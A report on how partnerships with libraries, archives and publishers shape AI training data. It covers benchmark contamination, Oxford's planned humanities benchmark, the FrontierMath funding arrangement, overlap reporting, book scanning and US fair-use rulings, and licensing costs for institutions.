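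Liu then had a language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, and deleted suspicious paragraphs. A search of the new corpus using different clues still found at least four late books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed these leaks, so testing a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for checking the documents.

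Library dates work well by comparison, though some leaks remain. How much those leaks matter depends on the test. A 1960s volume of the House journal could spoil a test of whether a model can predict the civil rights movement, but it won't help the model write Python.

A strict historical cut-off also greatly reduces a model's performance. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6% and the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4%. A commercial developer would never end its training data at 1930, but it could train research models with recent cut-offs. Kocur describes ChronoGPT, a series of models for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. A dated archive from a partner would make such a series easier to build and check.

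### Partners supply the sources of many tests

Test makers need reliable text with clear answers, so they often use encyclopedias, textbooks, exam papers and question-and-answer sites. Developers would most like to buy these same texts. A scraped corpus might contain part of a textbook without the answer key, whereas the publisher's file would have every exercise next to its solution.

A partnership could therefore increase contamination while improving the corpus in every other way. Contamination may already affect comparisons between corpora. The small Common Pile model may have scored higher than the FineWeb model on academic tests because it learned more science from research papers, or because its sources resemble the tests more closely. Counting the overlap between each source and the tests would help distinguish these explanations, although it would miss paraphrases.

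Developers also seek out similar material. The Soofi team trained on reworded practice questions from standard tests. This is common, and the practice questions are separate from the test itself. But the MuSR experiment suggests that training on one half of a test can raise the score on the other half, so any gain from the practice questions may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

A developer that gets text from partners at least knows which documents are most likely to contain test questions. It could remove a textbook's exercises and keep the chapters, or keep the whole book and test the model on questions from another source.

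### Oxford's corpus and benchmark

Oxford plans to produce training data and a test from the same collections. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a project, running from September 2026 to August 2027, to assemble a training corpus from Oxford's digitised texts, train a language model and build a benchmark for humanities research. The benchmark's tasks include transcribing manuscripts, finding names in historical text and comparing literature across languages. The team intends to publish the model, code, data and benchmark openly.

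Bodleian Libraries' description of the benchmark as the "first-ever" for humanities tasks seems overstated, because Hindermann, Marti and colleagues (2026) published a system in February that tests models on small humanities datasets with manually checked answers. Oxford's benchmark could still be the first of its scale or range.

To keep the test separate, the team should choose the test items before it assembles the corpus, and choose whole works rather than pages. If page 40 of a manuscript is in the test and page 41 is in the corpus, the model can learn the scribe's abbreviations and the names of the people involved. The team also has to remove other copies of the same work from the corpus, including printed editions, translations and articles that quote it at length. Oxford's catalogue should make many of these easy to find, and the team could search the corpus text for the rest.

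Keeping test questions out of the project's own training data wouldn't be enough to make the test a fair comparison with other models. Oxford has been putting its collections online for decades, so crawlers have probably collected some of them. OpenAI also has the dissertation scans that the Bodleian supplied. If the benchmark used those dissertations, OpenAI's models could have an advantage over everyone else's, including Oxford's. The best test items would be pages that nobody has yet transcribed or put online.

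Publishing the benchmark creates another problem, since the next crawl could collect it. The team could immediately publish half of the items and a fingerprint of the other half, which would stay private for a few years. This would delay part of the promised open release but keep the benchmark useful for longer.

### FrontierMath and its paying customer

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test. OpenAI paid for this set of very hard mathematics problems, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 then set a record on it, scoring about 25% when earlier models had scored about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's funding.

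Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions for all but 50, and for those it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

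Epoch AI said in its first public reply, quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports the same promise. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it, but outsiders couldn't check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best.

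The reply also said that OpenAI had not seen a held-out set of problems. The later account explained that Epoch AI was still finalising this set and that OpenAI would get the problem statements. Epoch AI therefore couldn't have used those 50 problems to independently confirm the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. Sharing the statements also weakens the protection, since a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

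A set of 50 is also small. Suppose a model solves 25% of problems of this difficulty. Its score on 50 problems would typically vary by about six percentage points by chance. Its scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 held-out ones would have to differ by about 13 points to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so a held-out set of this size could reveal serious cheating but not a small advantage.

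Another drawback of keeping the problems private is that few people can check them for errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI now states on the same page that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

A library could easily end up in Epoch AI's position. If a developer funds the digitisation of a collection and the library then uses that collection to test models, the developer will already have the material. A written contract should forbid the developer from training on the test items, allow the library to disclose who paid, and deny the developer access to the held-out questions and answers.

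### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues propose that any developer that publishes a score on a public test should also release its training data or report how much of the test was in it. They compare this to statisticians publishing a margin of error with an estimate. In 2024, they checked the main models of 30 developers and found that nine met a minimum standard. Four of the nine had open training data, and the other five had published an analysis of the overlap or had filtered the tests out beforehand. Google had given too little detail for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the remaining 20 developers had published no analysis.

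No model met the requirement on test overlap in Islam and Zaman's 2026 audit. This doesn't necessarily mean that practice has got worse, because Zhang and colleagues used a less strict standard, giving credit for any meaningful figures with a clear method.

Overlap figures can miss paraphrases, just as the filters can. A developer that counts only shared word sequences could truthfully report almost no overlap with MBPP even if its data contained a paraphrase of every exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that developers use a small model trained to recognise semantic duplicates and publish the score on a second test of the same skill. A gain on only one of the tests would suggest that the model had learned that test rather than the skill.

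With partners' identifiers, a developer could report which parts of a test overlapped with which sources, instead of giving a single percentage. It could say, for example, that 60% of a reading test's passages were in its encyclopedia feed and 2% of its questions were in scraped pages. Readers could then judge whether the overlap mattered for that test.

Some test makers put a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to identify the files and leave them out of training data. Partners could preserve these strings when they deliver text. But the string is lost when someone copies only the question, and a passage that existed before the test never had one in its original source.

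### Libraries as keepers of private tests

Institutions might help testing more by holding material back than by supplying it. Libraries have millions of untranscribed pages, and experts who can write and check the answers. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko tested 11 models on 1,030 pages of eighteenth-century Russian books from the National Library of Russia. Levchenko describes the dataset as free of contamination, which is plausible for obscure books, though outsiders can't confirm it for models with secret training data.

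Zhang and colleagues note that a private test requires everyone to trust the organisation that runs it, unless that organisation shares the questions with a reliable third party. A national library could be that third party, provided that the companies whose models it tests don't pay for the work. It could let a few independent scholars inspect the questions, and they might catch errors like FrontierMath's sooner. Documents that an archive withholds at random for an audit could also serve as test material until the audit ends.

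The hardest part is running the test without revealing the questions. The library can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but to test a closed model it has to send its questions to a company. The contract should forbid the company to store them, but the library should still assume that each question is safe to use only once. It could publish the questions after each round, which would also let other people check the marking, and write new ones for the next.

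Such tests would cover only what libraries know well, like reading old handwriting or dating a text. A library has no advantage in writing programming problems, where Spiesberger and colleagues found the most duplicates. Textbook publishers and exam boards could cover more school and university subjects, but they would have to keep the new questions out of the files they sell to developers.

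## How much training data could partnerships supply, and who would pay?

The collections that institutions have already prepared could make up about 1% to 17% of a large model's training run, depending on how many of them a developer uses and how often it repeats them. But developers can also keep scraping text, or buy second-hand books and scan them. A US court has ruled in favour of buying and scanning books.

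### The supply estimate

*OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard’s libraries* (O'Brien, 2025) compares Harvard's 242 billion tokens with the more than 30 trillion that Meta reported for its latest model at the time. Harvard's tokens would be about 0.8% of Meta's total. That total includes images and video, so Harvard's share of the text alone would be somewhat higher. Other published totals are similar, at 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and 27 trillion for the 2026 model Soofi S, though the largest closed models may have used more.

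The table starts with Harvard's collection, adds others row by row, and compares each running total with 30 trillion tokens. The last column assumes that a model trains on the text four times, which earlier research found does almost no harm.

| Collections | Total tokens (trillions) | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's books | 0.24 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Plus Boston's newspapers and the Genios press archive | 0.41 | 1.4% | 5.4% |
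| Plus the "Open Culture" section of Common Corpus | 1.29 | 4.3% | 17% |
| Plus HathiTrust's out-of-copyright books | 2.9 | 10% | 39% |
| Plus the rest of HathiTrust | 5.7 | 19% | 76% |

The first three rows cover text that already exists in a usable form, although Genios charges for its articles and Harvard's current terms forbid commercial use. The last two are much more speculative. HathiTrust holds 19 million digitised volumes (Vautour, 2026, *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books*). The estimate assumes that they average about 246,000 tokens each, as Harvard's do, and that 40% are out of copyright. It also ignores duplicates, although research libraries often own the same titles. If a third of HathiTrust's volumes were surplus copies, the final total would fall from 5.7 trillion tokens to about 4.2 trillion.

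Assuming four passes is also generous for this kind of text. Most of it is old, and O'Brien notes that Harvard's books include debunked medical theories and colonial narratives, so few developers would want it to fill a sixth of a training run. But the table leaves out licensed collections whose size isn't public, such as Wiley's journals. Partnerships can also matter much more in a smaller language. Genios alone supplied 18% of the German text in Soofi S's first training stage.

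### What US courts have decided

In the United States, whether a developer needs a licence depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a judge found that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use. He also found that buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper was fair use, because the company had only replaced copies it owned with more convenient ones. But he found that the company had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies.

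Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A second California judge ruled for a developer, Meta, in June 2025 but said that such copying will often be illegal.

The first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS to use as training data. Each had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by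 how well they answered it. The opinions were free for anyone to use, but the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's tool could only return existing passages from court opinions, so the decision doesn't settle the question for models that generate text. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Many other cases are still open. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) quotes a *Publishers Weekly* count of at least 15 lawsuits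 by authors and roughly 10 by publishers.

These rulings affect institutions differently. The ROSS decision should help publishers of reference works and annotated editions, at least against developers of competing products, because these works add original text to public domain material. It does little for a library whose catalogue mainly records facts such as authors and dates. The Anthropic ruling weakens the position of any publisher whose books are on sale, because a developer may need to buy only one copy of each.

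Anthropic had already chosen that route before the ruling. It hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". According to the Northern District of California order, he emailed major publishers about licences in spring 2024 but let those conversations lapse and turned to booksellers.

### Buying books and cutting them up

Scanning a book is faster and cheaper if the operator cuts off its spine, which destroys the book. Anthropic called its effort to scan books this way Project Panama. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reprints part of a *Washington Post* article, based on court documents, reporting that the company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year. A proposal quoted by Literary Hub called for a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million books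 in six months. If those books were as long as Harvard's, they would contain roughly 120 to 490 billion tokens. Modern books are probably shorter, but a single company could still have matched Harvard's collection within a year.

These figures suggest a cost of very roughly $10 per book. According to Slashdot, HarperCollins's three-year licence paid $5,000 per title, split equally between publisher and author. A developer that trusts the Anthropic ruling therefore has a strong financial reason not to license books it can buy.

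Amazon does the same thing. Reporters for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* put a tracking device in an order of books and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. An anonymous employee says in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* that staff cut off the spines, fed the pages through 20 to 25 scanners and threw the loose sheets into large boxes. Some of the books looked like they came from libraries. Amazon told KTNV, a local television station, only that it buys books through commercial channels to develop and improve its products.

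The evidence about other buyers is weaker. In *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026), an antiquarian bookseller describes an email from someone at a company called 2077AI, who wanted 3,001 titles and a quote for shipping to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021. The email didn't mention AI training, and the company didn't answer the reporter's questions. ISBNdb, a book database company, advertised bulk orders of printed books for AI developers. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* describes its sales pitch that old print contains no AI-generated text. 404 Media reported that after the coverage, ISBNdb said publicly that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and had only been testing interest.

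According to a report quoted by FlowingData, booksellers suspect that buyers are working through the list of ISBNs, because the very large orders never include rare books without one. If so, scanning purchased books competes mainly with modern publishers. A developer can't buy a library's manuscripts, or the only surviving copy of an eighteenth-century pamphlet, from a second-hand shop. Anthropic says that none of its data programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

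Developers may also prefer libraries for legal reasons. A lawyer at Microsoft told O'Brien that public domain text was a prudent place to start because it was less controversial than text still in copyright. A licence can also provide things that a printed copy can't, such as new articles, the right to show passages to users, and protection against a later court ruling.

### The records a developer keeps for itself

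The Anthropic case also shows that a developer can keep good records of books when it needs to. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Anthropic used ISBNs and file fingerprints to identify books because it wanted to avoid training on several copies of the same text, compare the effects of different kinds of book, and stop its chatbot from reproducing copyrighted passages. Before downloading from a third pirate library, its engineers compared it with what they had taken from the second and downloaded only the two million copies that were missing. When the company started buying books, its staff made a database of the ones they wanted, with complete metadata.

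The same information later helped authors. Both sides in the lawsuit used such methods to find the plaintiffs' books, and the ISBNs led to the copyright registrations. This weakens the argument that developers can't list the works they use, at least for published books. But outsiders learned about the records only because authors sued. Anthropic also handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of several models' training data, then took it back, and the dispute about it was unresolved when the judge ruled on fair use.

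| Source of text | Cost to the developer | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Low per page | Web address and capture time, but usually no author or licence |
| Pirate libraries | $1.5 billion settlement for Anthropic | ISBNs and fingerprints, which became public through a lawsuit |
| Buying and scanning | Very roughly $10 per book | Page images and the developer's own catalogue, both private |
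| Licensing | $5,000 per title in HarperCollins's case | The publisher's identifiers, if the developer keeps them |
| Open release | Nothing, except for whoever funds it | The institution's public catalogue record |

A developer can therefore have a better record of the edition for a book it bought than for a web page, and possibly a better one than for a licensed file whose identifiers it has thrown away. The main weakness is that nobody outside the company can check this record. Publishers also have no reason to tell buyers of second-hand books about corrections.

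### Costs and bargaining power for institutions

Scanning is expensive for libraries. O'Brien describes Boston Public Library's painstaking work to scan and curate New England's French-language newspapers, and says that demand for training data now helps pay for projects librarians wanted to do anyway. Harvard's costs were unusually low because Google had already scanned its books.

Institutions also bear costs when developers take text without an agreement. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for multimedia downloads has risen 50% since January 2024, and that scrapers account for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Small donations from readers have traditionally paid for Wikimedia's servers. Libraries that publish page images could face a similar problem, because images take far more bandwidth than text and most libraries have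 fewer engineers than Wikimedia.

Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) warn in *From scraping to ethical sharing* that blocking crawlers can make a site harder to find through search engines and exclude it from chatbots' answers. Blocking also works best against well-known crawlers, since a site's operators can't easily block one they don't know about. Offering a bulk download or a paid feed should reduce the load on the site, but only if developers use it instead of crawling.

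Small institutions negotiate from a weak position. Constantin and colleagues say these institutions often lack the lawyers and technical staff to make a deal, and can't easily tell whether an offer is fair because prices are usually secret. Developers know which institutions need money. In the documents described by Price, Anthropic's staff discussed approaching the New York Public Library or "a new library that is chronically underfunded". It isn't clear whether the company approached either.

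Constantin and colleagues explain that public bodies in the EU generally can't grant exclusive access to public sector data or charge more than their processing costs. But the EU's Open Data Directive allows libraries, museums and archives to charge more. It also allows them to grant exclusive rights in return for digitisation, generally for no more than ten years.

### HathiTrust's grant and the UK plan

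Institutions could strengthen their position by acting together. Cohen (2026) notes in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that HathiTrust already has more than 200 member libraries. On 27 August 2026, HathiTrust announced a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation for Transparent Books, a project with Authors Alliance and Cohen's library at Northeastern University.

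The project aims to improve HathiTrust's catalogue data and text quality, build better search tools, and provide verified text for research, including the training of specialised language models. These improvements would address several faults in Harvard's dataset, which comes from the same generation of Google scans. But the project has just begun, and Vautour describes it as strictly for noncommercial use. Unless that changes, it will add nothing to the supply for companies such as OpenAI, and the last two rows of the estimate will remain hypothetical for them.

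The $5 million grant comes to about 26 cents per volume, which could pay for software and staff but not for rescanning the books. According to Slashdot, the publisher Wiley alone reported $49 million in AI licensing revenue in its 2026 financial year, almost fifty times the grant's average annual value. Developers are evidently willing to pay for recent scholarship, while libraries depend mainly on gifts and grants to fund their work on older books.

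The British government has proposed a more commercial approach. In January 2026, *AI systems could use Met Office and National Archives data* (Milmo, 2026) reported that ministers planned to license content from national institutions, including the National Library of Scotland. This was a statement of intent rather than a signed agreement. A national scheme could give small museums the same lawyers and prices as large ones, but it could also lead the government to favour the collections that sell best.

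### Does paid access enclose a commons?

Khattar and Kostakis compare Wikimedia's deals with enclosure, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia on the understanding that everyone could use it. AI companies turn the volunteers' work into private models, and contributors can't agree to public uses while refusing corporate ones.

The same Wikipedia articles are still free to download, so one could object that Wikipedia isn't fenced off. Khattar and Kostakis accept much of this. They argue that charging heavy commercial users is fair, and that enclosure begins when a few companies negotiate secret terms without the community's involvement. They worry more about dependence, because a company that provides much of the budget could influence decisions by threatening to leave.

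They propose a levy on large AI users, a limit on the share of Wikimedia's budget that can come from one client or industry, and more money for small language editions. The limit seems the most practical, since the Wikimedia Foundation could adopt it alone, but the public could check it only if the foundation published how much each client paid. A levy would be harder to enforce while the same text is available in free data dumps.

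### Who can afford a licence, and who gets asked?

Another objection is that licences favour the richest developers. At HarperCollins's price, a million books would cost $5 billion. Few companies could pay that, and Constantin and colleagues say that high prices and legal complexity have already shut out smaller developers. Buying and scanning a million books would cost perhaps $10 million, which is also beyond most university laboratories. Open release helps them much more. O'Brien quotes a statement by Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, that Harvard's dataset would "democratize the creation of new AI models". It does give small developers access to the data, but they still need the computing power to use it.

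Authors complain that publishers sometimes sell their work without asking them. The HarperCollins deal shows that a publisher can pay only for participating titles and give authors half. Buying second-hand books is worse for authors, because nobody asks them and they receive no royalty on the sale. The problem doesn't arise with most library books, because their copyright has expired. It will arise for HathiTrust, whose project includes books still in copyright. Part of Authors Alliance's role there is to bring authors into the discussion.

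| Concern | Exclusive licence | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | One developer controls access to the licensed copy | Everyone has access, but companies needn't give anything back |
| Small developers | They can't use that copy | They get the same text as large companies |
| Authors | They can share the fee if their contracts allow it | The institution needs their permission unless copyright has expired |
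| Money for the institution | Potentially high | Usually a grant or gift, with nothing from later users |

Open release gives more people access to a collection, but an exclusive licence earns the library more money. As a compromise, the library can grant a non-exclusive licence and offer a short period of early access to whoever pays for the scanning. This seems the best option for public domain books, provided that the library sets the release date in the contract. Open release is rarely possible for recent books and journals because too many people own the rights.

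### The VIADUCT proposals

Constantin and colleagues wrote their report for VIADUCT, a project that the French research institute Inria runs in association with the OECD's network of AI experts. The report draws on 25 interviews and two workshops and does not represent the OECD's official position. It identifies five obstacles to data sharing: the cost of making a deal, poor data quality, the need for permission, confidentiality, and disagreement over payment.

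Old library books mostly avoid the problems of permission and confidentiality, so a pilot with them could concentrate on the other three. Technology alone is unlikely to solve those. For example, "smart contracts" can automatically charge a developer for each file it downloads, but Constantin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the terms after the download. It also isn't practical yet to pay contributors according to how much their data influences a model's answers.

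VIADUCT plans to start with an economic framework for how data contributes to an AI system's value, and then run experiments in particular sectors. It has not chosen the sectors, but mentions cultural collections and media archives as possibilities. In a useful trial, a dozen libraries would offer similar collections, half through individual negotiations and half through a shared licence with published prices. The organisers could then compare the two groups' income, legal costs, number of small developers that signed up, and number of buyers that agreed to return a list of the documents they used.
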